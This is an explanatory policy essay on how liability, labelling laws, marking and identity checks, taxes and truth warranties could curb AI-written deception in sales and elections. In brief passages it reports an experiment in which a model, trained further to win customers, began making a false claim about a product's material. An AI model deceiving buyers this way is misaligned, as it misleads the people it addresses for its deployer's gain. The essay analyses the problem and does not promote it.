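Raising damages to make up for the low chance that a seller will have to pay leaves more sellers judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what they owe. A national brand can pay $600,000 and perhaps $12 million. A small company might be able to pay damages equal to the harm, but not 20 times as much.

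A strong argument against relying on liability is that sellers may never be sued. Few buyers will sue over $30, and many never discover that they overpaid. AI makes this worse if it helps sellers vary their claims, because buyers then have trouble recognising that they share a complaint.

Liability can be cheap or expensive to run, depending on the kind of harm. Shavell (2012) found that negligence has an inherent cost advantage over regulation, because courts examine conduct only after it has done harm and can therefore do so in more detail. Under liability, nobody has to review the true descriptions. But when harm is constant and spread over many people, as with industrial pollution that affects millions, an example from Shavell's 2005 survey, measuring each person's loss can cost more than preventing it. Liability is probably best suited to established companies that make checkable claims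 about expensive products, and worst suited to short-lived shops that sell cheap ones.

Political messages are a harder case. The supporter who made the hospital video knows that the candidate never promised to close the hospital, so the sender again has the better information. But the truth of many other political claims is in dispute, and the government has a stake in the answer, which is a reason to keep regulators away from them. A court also has to decide what is true, but it does so one complaint at a time and after hearing both sides.

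The case for making senders pay afterwards is weaker when they may be unable to pay for the harm. Using the earlier figures, the video could cost the county's residents $60 million if it changes the result. Even a one in 100 chance of changing the result is an expected harm of $600,000, which is more than most campaign volunteers could pay. A campaign committee may also have little money left after polling day. Payment also can't give the county the representative it would otherwise have chosen.

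The supporter is also likely to escape paying for that loss. Courts traditionally hold defendants liable only if they were more likely than not to have caused the harm. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the video decided the election, the supporter owes nothing for the result. Shavell describes an alternative called proportional liability, under which the defendant would pay 10 per cent of the harm, or $6 million here. In theory, this would give the supporter the right incentive, but a court would have to estimate how many votes one video changed. Voters would also need a right to sue over an election result, which American law does not generally give them.

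Courts would at least have far fewer such cases to hear than a regulator would have messages to review. But Shavell points out that people's private reasons for suing can differ from society's interest in the suit. For example, a candidate might sue over a truthful advertisement just to discredit it before the vote.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators do not know enough about risks to control them properly, and liability is weakened when defendants escape suit or cannot pay.

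### Who might have to pay

The deployer is the obvious defendant. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that courts look at how much control the user had over the output and whether the developer could foresee the harm. If someone uses ChatGPT to draft a contract and the contract contains errors, the paper predicts that courts would hold the user liable. By the same reasoning, a shop that reads and posts an AI-written pitch should answer for it, as it would for a pitch from a human copywriter.

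Liability is less clear when an AI agent writes and sends messages that nobody at the shop reads. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some legal scholars want to extend this rule to AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit one. LawAI suggests that giving agents legal duties would fill this gap. A legislature could instead make the deployer strictly liable for whatever its agent sends.

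A plaintiff could sue the developer for negligence by showing that it failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing whether its model invents product features. The developer would probably reply that the person who wrote the prompt caused the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026), which uses copyright examples, concludes that a user's malicious prompt can break the chain of causation back to the developer. But the developer may still share liability if it carelessly built a tool that was very easy to exploit. A video generator that produces a convincing fake of any named candidate on request might be such a tool.

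Product liability is mostly limited to physical harm. It also fits AI awkwardly because a model can change after its release, a problem that UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses. The article also reports that the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another theory, unjust enrichment, under which a court orders a developer to give up profits it made unfairly at other people's expense. The court doesn't have to measure the victims' losses. But this would do little to deter false sales pitches, because a developer may earn only a few cents for writing one. Taking the seller's profit would also be too weak a deterrent unless the seller usually lost in court. In the worked example, a seller with a 5 per cent chance of giving up $400,000 has an expected loss of $20,000.

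American law also has a theory of liability for companies that supply the means of deception. In 1922, the Supreme Court sided with the FTC against Winsted Hosiery, a manufacturer that labelled underwear as wool although some of it contained very little wool. Shopkeepers knew what they were buying, but the labels deceived their customers. A developer that sells a tool for writing fake customer reviews is in a similar position. The theory is harder to apply to a general writing tool, because most people use it honestly and the developer supplies no false label of its own.

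Holding a platform liable would rest on its role as a gatekeeper. Shavell explains that making one party liable for harm done by another can make sense if the first can control the wrongdoer or withhold a service the wrongdoer needs. A marketplace can remove a listing, and it has money when the seller has none. In the United States, Section 230 is an obstacle to most such claims. A developer has a weaker argument for the same protection, because its own model, not another person, wrote the false sentence.

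Holding several companies liable for the same harm can leave none of them with enough reason to prevent it. Suppose the developer, the seller and the platform would each pay a third of a $600,000 harm, and any one of them could prevent it by spending $250,000. Prevention would cost less than the harm, but no company will spend $250,000 to avoid paying $200,000. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem, because if only one company fails to take reasonable care, it has to pay for the whole harm.

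None of these theories works if nobody can trace the message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that harm from AI agents is hard to attribute because a web page, a model, the agent's permissions and a lack of human review may all contribute to it. It argues that liability therefore requires a record of what the system did and why. For advertising, this would mean keeping the prompt, the final message and a list of recipients. A deceptive seller has an incentive to delete these records, so a duty to keep them would have to apply before any harm occurred.

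Burtell and Woodside think effective liability would make companies much more hesitant to deploy untruthful persuasive AI, although in 2023 neither author knew of a major case that had succeeded. The legal standard for deception may also need to change. Burtell and Woodside point out that customers easily recognise puffery in an advertisement but might take it seriously from a personal assistant they trust. If the assistant recommends "the best watch case ever" because its developer earns a commission, the usual excuse for puffery is much weaker.

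### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would cover much deceptive persuasion. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, along with distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A buyer's loss on an overpriced watch case and damage to a candidate's reputation could therefore both count.

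Under the bill, people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its system. They could also sue under strict liability if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. To win a design claim, they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A buyer might cite El and Zou's experiment, in which the model mentioned a material only after it had been trained to win customers. A strict liability claim looks harder to win, because few judges would consider a false statement about a watch case unreasonably dangerous.

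The bill is easier on deployers. They would be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer could not be brought to court or could not pay. The supporter who made the hospital video would probably count as misusing the generator. A shop that asked for a sales pitch and posted the result probably would not. If the developer was in court and solvent, the judge would have to dismiss the shop from the case on request. That outcome fits poorly with Calabresi's test, since the shop could have checked the data sheet. The FTC could still pursue the shop under existing law.

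Individuals, classes of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general could sue under the bill. Companies are not on that list, so it is unclear whether an honest rival that lost sales could sue, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. The bill would also make foreign providers of AI systems register an agent, which should make them easier to sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, people would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help buyers who learn the truth late. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

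Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would go further on platforms. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. PYMNTS reports that it would also end Section 230. A social network could then face claims over the hospital video, but the rival candidate would still have to show that the network had broken some other law.

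The White House has also supported liability. In October, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that existing law covered AI agents that act on their own. In the same month, the House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could matter a great deal for persuasion, because the people who receive a deceptive message are often not the developer's customers.

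Much of the other activity in Congress concerns different dangers. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). In September, senators discussed a duty of care for catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone who merely overpaid.

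Some proposals would reduce liability instead. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts the "stick" of lawsuits with a "carrot", immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. Immunity could encourage companies to be open about their mistakes, but buyers would bear any losses from deceptive messages that the audits failed to prevent.

### Collecting small losses

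A right to sue is worth little to someone who has lost $30. In a class action, one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, so the 20,000 buyers in the worked example could bring a single claim for $600,000. A lawyer might take that case for a share of the award. But a court has to find that the buyers have enough in common, and if an AI system told each of them something different, the company will argue that they don't. Companies also write terms that make customers give up class actions. The AI LEAD Act would ban developers and deployers from using terms that waive rights or rule out legal procedures for claims under the bill. That ban would probably cover class-action waivers.

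Statutory damages are fixed sums that a victim can collect without proving the size of the loss. American law already allows people to claim $500 for certain unlawful telemarketing calls. Awarding $600 to each of the 20,000 buyers would cost the company $12 million, the amount needed for full deterrence when its chance of paying is 5 per cent. But the prospect of $600 would attract more lawsuits. If the chance of paying rose to 50 per cent, $1.2 million would be enough, and the company would face ten times that amount.

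Public enforcement doesn't require victims to organise. An attorney general can sue on behalf of people who don't know they were deceived, and can seek penalties as well as compensation. For losses that money cannot replace, Shavell recommends fines on top of damages, so that the wrongdoer pays for the full harm without the victim receiving more than is useful. Fines could also cover damage to public trust, which no individual can sue over. However, an agency with a fixed staff can bring only a limited number of cases.

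Liability doesn't help if the sender has no money. Legislators could require sellers to carry liability insurance, as they do for drivers. Few poor sellers would buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover pays to insure $90,000 that they could never have lost. Compulsory insurance improves behaviour if the insurer can see how careful the seller is and charge accordingly. If it can't, the seller has less reason to be careful than they would without insurance, because the insurer pays. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance would help the victims of careless sellers more than the victims of sellers who lie.

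A deposit might work better against dishonest sellers. A marketplace could hold back several weeks of a new seller's income and use it to repay buyers if the seller's claims prove false. It would have a strong reason to do so if it were liable for what the seller could not pay. The supporter who posted the hospital video has no similar income to hold back. For people with too few assets to be deterred by a lawsuit, Shavell's remaining suggestion is criminal liability, since they may still fear prison. But prosecutors would first have to find out who made the video.

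## The case for rules that apply in advance

A court that decides the hospital case two years after the vote can make the supporter pay, but the winner will still be in office. Courts sometimes cancel elections, as Romania's Constitutional Court did in December 2024, when it annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The country voted again in May 2025. Few judges would go that far over one video in a county race, so advocates of advance rules want someone to stop the video, or at least label it, before anyone votes. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a consumer group's list of state bills, notes that a deepfake could appear days or hours before an election, with no time left to debunk it.

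A buyer can at least get a refund, so the argument for advance rules in marketing rests on small, scattered losses and on sellers whom nobody can sue. In the earlier example, a company earned $400,000 from a false claim and had a 5 per cent chance of paying for it, so damages had to reach $8 million before the lie stopped being profitable. A rule that requires AI-generated messages to be labelled can raise that chance, because an inspector has to prove only that AI made the message and that the label is missing, not that anyone believed the message or lost money. If the chance of paying rose to 80 per cent, a penalty of $500,000 would be enough to cancel the expected profit. The drawback is that such a rule punishes the missing label rather than the lie, so a seller can add the label and keep making the false claim.

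Advance rules can also bind companies that have money and a known address. The supporter who made the hospital video may never be found, but the developer of the video generator could mark its output, and a platform could check who is paying for an advertisement before running it.

Honest senders have to obey these rules too, which is their main cost. Suppose a rule costs c for every message it covers, a share f of those messages is deceptive, each deceptive message does harm H, and the rule prevents a share s of that harm. The rule is worthwhile if

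f × s × H > c

Suppose a rule costs 50 cents a message and one message in 1,000 is deceptive, so the rule costs $500 for each deceptive message. If a deceptive message does $10,000 of harm, the rule is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than 5 per cent of that harm. If a deceptive message does only $100 of harm, the rule isn't worthwhile even if it prevents all of it. Advance rules therefore make the most sense for messages that can do a lot of damage, such as fake footage of a candidate, and the least sense when they cover every sentence that an AI system helps to write.

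### Labels and bans in American elections

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even with a warning. California and Texas passed the first such laws in 2019, but most states passed theirs in 2024 or later.

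Other counts differ slightly. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026) counts Maryland as the 30th state. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) listed California among the states with bans, but a court has since overturned California's ban.

State disclosure laws vary widely. California requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado also requires a disclosure in the file's metadata (information stored with the file), along with the tool that made the deepfake and the date and time it was made, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Some states require a label only if the content is likely to deceive a reasonable person.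 Some laws apply all year, and others apply only for a set period before an election, such as 90 days.

A few states use property rights instead. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that candidates in Montana and Virginia can sue over an unauthorised AI imitation much as a company would sue over a copied trademark. In most states with deepfake laws, Wiley adds, the candidate shown in a video can ask a court to order whoever paid for it to take it down. For the hospital video, that right might be more useful than any fine, provided a judge could hear the case within four days.

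### Louisiana and Maryland

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026) prohibits using AI to make certain campaign messages about a candidate without a "clear and understandable" disclosure. The rule applies only to messages that a reasonable observer would take for an authentic record of what the candidate said or did, and that falsely appear to replace someone else's likeness with the candidate's.

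The second condition clearly describes a face swap, in which software puts the candidate's face on an actor's body. But the supporter made the hospital video with a video generator, which can invent the whole scene, so a defence lawyer could argue that the video replaced nobody's likeness and needed no label.

The law covers messages that openly ask for a vote, and messages that people could reasonably understand only as an appeal for one. Courts must consider how soon the election is and whether the message is aimed mainly at people who can vote in it. Because the hospital video appeared in the county four days before polling day, the law would probably cover it even though it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

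Under Louisiana's law on political ads, a person who leaves out the required label faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $2,000, or both, but only if they intended to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. A campaign that forgot the label would break the law without facing that penalty. The law took effect on 1 August (Gallinaro, 2026, *Effective August 1st, creators of Louisiana political ads must provide disclosure*). It does not cover candidates for federal office, so it does not require a label on a fake video of someone running for Congress.

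Louisiana passed a separate law for telephone calls, *House Bill No. 639* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026). If a campaign call uses AI to imitate a public figure's voice, the caller must disclose this at the beginning. The state's Board of Ethics can fine a caller up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, without having to prove intent to deceive.

Maryland's law bans some deepfakes outright. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) defines a deepfake as a realistic but false depiction of a person that an ordinary viewer would take for a real recording. A prosecutor must show that someone made, used or spread it knowingly or recklessly to produce materially false information, and intended one of several results, such as influencing how people vote. The prosecutor must also show that the deepfake harmed a voter, a potential voter or a petition, or that its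 maker intended such harm.

The law doesn't define harm to a voter. Giving someone a false polling date so that they miss the election is surely harm. It is less clear whether it is also harm to persuade someone to vote against a candidate over a threat to the hospital that the candidate never made. If it isn't, the ban could miss deceptions like the hospital video.

A label alone doesn't make a deepfake lawful in Maryland, but it might help the defence. If a large caption makes clear throughout that AI made the video, an ordinary viewer might not take it for a real recording, and the video would then fall outside the definition.

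| | Louisiana: advertisements | Louisiana: calls | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Label AI imitations of state and local candidates | Disclose an AI imitation of a public figure's voice at the start | Don't use deepfakes to mislead and harm voters |
| Intent | Needed for the penalty | Not needed | Knowledge or recklessness, plus an intent to influence voters or mislead them about voting |
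| Maximum penalty | $2,000 and two years in prison | $2,500, then $5,000 | $5,000 and five years in prison |
| Enforcer | District attorneys | Board of Ethics | State prosecutor |
| Broadcasters | Exempt if they had no control over the advertisement | Exempt for other people's content | Exempt in some cases, including if they were paid and tried in good faith to check it |

Louisiana and Maryland give broadcasters different incentives. In Louisiana, a television station is not liable if it had no input into the advertisement. A station in Maryland that accepts money for a deepfake has a reason to check it first, unless federal law requires the station to run the candidate's advertisement. Neither state puts a similar duty on social networks, and Maryland exempts online services wherever Section 230 protects them.

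Maryland's election administrator can also act before the vote. The administrator must publish a correction after a credible report of false information about voting rights, election results, or how, when or where to vote. The administrator may also seek a court order to remove the false information, but not against a platform that merely hosts someone else's post. The state election board can sue to recover the cost of corrections, but it can win damages only with clear and convincing evidence that the sender spread the information deliberately or recklessly.

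None of these powers covers the hospital video, because it concerns a candidate's plans rather than the voting process. According to WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026), a board spokeswoman told the Baltimore Sun that the board forwards complaints outside its authority to the state prosecutor. A prosecutor would probably need far longer than four days to act on one.

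Both states therefore impose their penalties after the election, much as a court would award damages. Candace Turitto of the University of Maryland told the Sun that a campaign might accept a $5,000 fine as the price of a misleading advertisement. Prison is a stronger deterrent. The main advantage of these penalties over a lawsuit for damages is that nobody has to prove how many votes the video changed.

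### Why federal agencies have done less

Federal law doesn't specifically regulate deepfakes in political advertisements, as Wiley noted in June 2026. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI. Instead, its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses.

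That ban is narrow. It prohibits a candidate or a candidate's agent from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way, and it prohibits anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. It doesn't cover the supporter in the hospital case, who isn't a candidate's agent and isn't asking for money. The race is also for a county office, which the FEC doesn't oversee. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* adds that the decision doesn't require new disclaimers on political advertisements.

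The FEC currently can't enforce even this ban. By October 2026 it had only two members, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). It needs four for a quorum. Without a quorum, according to Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), it can't open investigations, issue fines or write rules. By early December the shortage had lasted 19 months, the longest in half a century, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

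The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, proposed a disclosure rule in *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024). Radio and television stations would ask political advertisers whether their advertisements contained AI-generated content. If they did, the station would tell the audience and record this in its public file, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule wouldn't have covered videos on social networks.

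The commissioners voted three to two along party lines for the proposal, but did not turn it into a rule in time for the 2026 campaign. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the commission, objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour" (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024).

Automated calls are the exception, because federal law already bans most of them to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that the ban covers AI voices. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices without consent. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the group wants to reach voters in more languages and considers the current rules a restriction on speech. Its proposal would limit the number of calls and let people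 opt out, but opponents fear a wave of deceptive calls just before elections. The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

### Europe's rules on political advertising

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 focuses on who paid for a political advertisement and why someone is seeing it. Since October 2025, these advertisements have had to carry a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned, with a link to a notice with details such as the amount spent. The EU is also setting up a public archive of online political advertisements.

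Online advertisers may use personal data to choose an audience only if people gave them the data and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Sponsors must disclose any use of AI to target or deliver an advertisement. In the three months before an election, sponsors of advertisements about it must be EU citizens, permanent residents from non-EU countries who can vote in it, or organisations based in the EU and not owned or controlled from outside the EU.

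None of this requires anyone to check whether the advertisement is true. The rules also exclude political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so they would probably not cover an unpaid supporter who posted the hospital video.

In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained about legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. A disclosure rule has therefore worked much like a ban on the largest advertising networks. Unpaid posts remain, including false ones, while little-known candidates have lost a cheap way to reach voters and answer attacks.

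### Labels and bans in marketing

Commercial rules deal with fake people more often than false claims. New York's law on synthetic performers applies when an advertiser uses AI or other software to create a human-looking performer who isn't recognisable as a particular real person. The advertisement's producer must disclose this conspicuously if they know about it. The law exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, television shows and games if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself.

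In New York, the seller of the watch case would have to label an AI-generated woman modelling it. The seller wouldn't have to label the claim that the case is silicone, even if an AI system had written it. The law therefore corrects a false belief about the model but not the false belief about the material, which is why the buyer loses money.

The FTC's rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, targets deception more directly. Businesses may not create or sell reviews from customers who don't exist or never used the product, and the rule explicitly covers AI-generated reviews. Businesses also may not buy reviews that they should have known were fake, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive. A business that knowingly breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. If the watch-case seller posted 200 invented reviews, the theoretical maximum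 would be about $10.6 million, and the FTC wouldn't have to work out what each buyer lost.

The FTC could already sue over deceptive reviews before 2024, but it usually couldn't obtain civil penalties for a first offence. A specific rule, written in advance, made those penalties available. Of the advance rules in American marketing law, this one probably best fits the AI-written deception it is supposed to prevent.

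The EU's AI Act contains a ban and disclosure duties. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Overpaying $14 for a watch case isn't significant harm, but there would be a much stronger case for applying the ban to an AI system that talked lonely pensioners into handing over their savings.

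Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video so that software can detect them. Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For clearly artistic or satirical work, a less intrusive disclosure is enough.

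The EU's definition of a deepfake includes existing objects as well as people. A realistic AI-generated picture of the watch case might therefore need a label, although the false description beside it would not. But someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, so an unpaid supporter could argue that the hospital video is exempt.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to bring that deadline forward to 2 December 2026. The proposed delay applied only to machine-readable marks, so deployers still had to label deepfakes from August.

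A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, developers would combine several kinds of marking because none was reliable enough alone, and deepfakes would carry a common European icon.

### Marking files and checking sellers

Developers can mark a file in two main ways. The first is to have the generator attach a signed record of how it made the file. The generator calculates a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can check whether the content has changed. Taking a screenshot or uploading the file to some websites removes the record. The second way is to have the generator hide a watermark in the image or sound itself. The watermark can survive copying, but a determined person may be able to damage it. Neither method helps if the supporter uses a generator that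 adds no mark.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but not in text, and to offer a free tool for detecting the marks. California delayed the start from January to August 2026 and extended the law to large platforms, which from January 2027 must show users any provenance information they find in a file. The platforms' duty matters because a hidden mark doesn't help voters unless someone shows it to them.

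For sales, identifying the seller may be more useful. Under the US INFORM Consumers Act, an online marketplace has to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of anyone who makes at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. If watch cases sell for $20 each, a seller reaches that threshold with the 250th case. A dishonest seller could stop at 249, having gained about $3,500 by passing off plastic as silicone, and start again under another name. The EU's Digital Services Act has no such threshold and requires all but small marketplaces to identify professional sellers before letting them trade.

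Taiwan has applied similar checks to advertising. Its 2024 anti-fraud law requires large advertising platforms to verify who places and pays for an advertisement, and a platform that fails in its duties can share liability for victims' losses. Identity checks complement liability because buyers can't sue a seller they can't find.

| Rule | Who must act | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
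|---|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms and platforms | In force since October 2025 | 6% of annual turnover or budget |
| New York synthetic performers law | Advertisers | In force since June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| FTC rule on reviews | Businesses | In force since October 2024 | $53,088 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Developers and deployers | In force since February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
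| EU AI Act, Article 50: deepfake labels | Deployers | In force since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: hidden marks | Developers | August 2026 for new systems; 2 December for older ones under the provisional deal | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large developers, then platforms | Developers since August 2026; platforms from January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
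| INFORM Consumers Act | US marketplaces | In force since June 2023 | $53,088 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act, seller checks | Marketplaces | In force since February 2024 | 6% of turnover |

### Testing models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer could also measure how readily it deceives people. The EU comes closest to requiring this. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess serious risks, and a voluntary code from July 2025 lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks they should test for. The code mainly addresses manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions, so a model that sometimes invents product details, such as the material of a watch case, would probably pass.

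Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in such tests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its main safety framework and chose to address it through its rules for users instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

A test before release can also miss later changes to the model. In El and Zou's experiment, the watch-case pitch mentioned silicone only after the model was trained further to win over customers. If a shop does that training itself, the developer's test results no longer apply to the model that writes the shop's pitches. A better rule might require whoever trains the model further to repeat the test, though a small shop may not know how.

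### Taxes and truth warranties

In a 2019 article for the New York Times, Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising. The rate would rise with a company's revenue, which would give the largest platforms a reason to charge for subscriptions instead. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 prize, suggested a flat 50 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

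Suppose a large platform can earn $10 a month from a user through advertising or $7 through a subscription. A 50 per cent tax on advertising revenue would cut the $10 to $5, so the platform would earn more by switching to subscriptions. It would then have less reason to promote false videos that keep people watching. Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022, at a top rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, the platform would still earn $9 from advertising, more than from a subscription.

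This tax differs from Pigou's corrective tax because it applies the same rate to honest and deceptive advertisements. But it does make rejecting a dubious advertisement cheaper for the platform. Turning away $1 million of advertising costs $1 million in revenue without the tax and $500,000 with it. The tax wouldn't directly affect the hospital video, since nobody paid to promote it.

Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, has proposed a voluntary alternative called a truth warranty, in which senders back a claim with a deposit. Anyone can challenge the claim, and if independent judges find it false, the challenger collects the money. Audiences can treat a sender's refusal to offer a warranty as a reason to doubt the claim.

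The deposit, W, has to be large enough to deter liars but small enough that honest sellers still offer the warranty. A liar who gains G from the false claim and loses the deposit with probability q stays away if q × W is greater than G. An honest seller offers the warranty if the profit from doing so is greater than W multiplied by the chance of wrongly losing it.

In the watch-case market, a seller who lies earns an extra $14 per case, and an honest seller of silicone cases makes $8 per case if buyers trust the claim. If the judges wrongly take the deposit from 5 per cent of honest sellers, an honest seller will accept any deposit below $160 per case. If 80 per cent of liars lose their deposits, any deposit above $17.50 deters them, so anything between $17.50 and $160 would work. If only 10 per cent of liars lose them, the deposit has to be between $140 and $160. At 5 per cent, it would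 have to exceed $280, which no honest seller would accept.

The proposal therefore depends on people willing to challenge false claims and judges who usually get the answer right. A laboratory can settle what a watch case is made of, but judges would find it much harder to rule on whether a candidate's budget would force the hospital to close. A deposit also favours rich senders, since a poor campaign may be unable to back even a true claim. In the case of the fake hospital video, the supporter would not offer a warranty, and voters would notice its absence only if warranties were already common.

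### Federal attempts to override state laws

Most US rules on AI that apply in advance come from the states, so Congress could remove many of them at once. In 2025 it considered barring states from regulating AI models for ten years. The Senate removed the measure from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). The number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 during the year.

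In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. The order also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. It asked the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace burdensome state laws with a national framework.

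An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The government has to win in court, an agency has to use a power Congress has given it, or Congress has to pass a new law. Louisiana and Maryland both passed their 2026 laws after the order, and Maryland officials were still handling complaints under theirs in November. A national disclosure standard could spare advertisers from following dozens of different rules. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, most of what remained for political deepfakes would be a federal ban that doesn't cover the hospital video and that the FEC can't currently enforce.

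## The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules often accept that deceptive messages do harm. In *The Misinformation Challenge*, a classical-liberal article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, Rice (2026) acknowledges that false information can lead people to refuse effective medical treatment or lose money on bad investments. Rice still considers government control of speech the greater danger. Other opponents argue that markets and critics already correct many lies, that existing laws cover most of the rest, or that fears about AI go beyond what the evidence supports.

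### When officials judge the truth

Even when a market fails, a government may not do better. Even a fair-minded agency would make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 100,000 political messages, of which 1,000 are false, and gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong. It blocks 950 false messages and 4,950 true ones. The agency does much better if it reviews only messages that draw complaints. If people complain about all 1,000 false messages and 1,000 true ones, it blocks 950 false messages and only 50 true ones.

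Officials may not be fair-minded, and their mistakes will then tend to favour their own side. Rice argues that officials are badly placed to judge political claims because they mostly use their power along partisan lines. Rice also expects such rules to expand, because terms like "harmful content" are vague enough that officials can stretch a rule against clear falsehoods to cover unpopular opinions.

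Governments also spread falsehoods. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of New York University's Brennan Center for Justice said that the current US administration repeats false claims about elections. The administration has also taken down government web pages that chatbots still cite as sources. A new federal agency that judged election claims would probably answer to the same administration.

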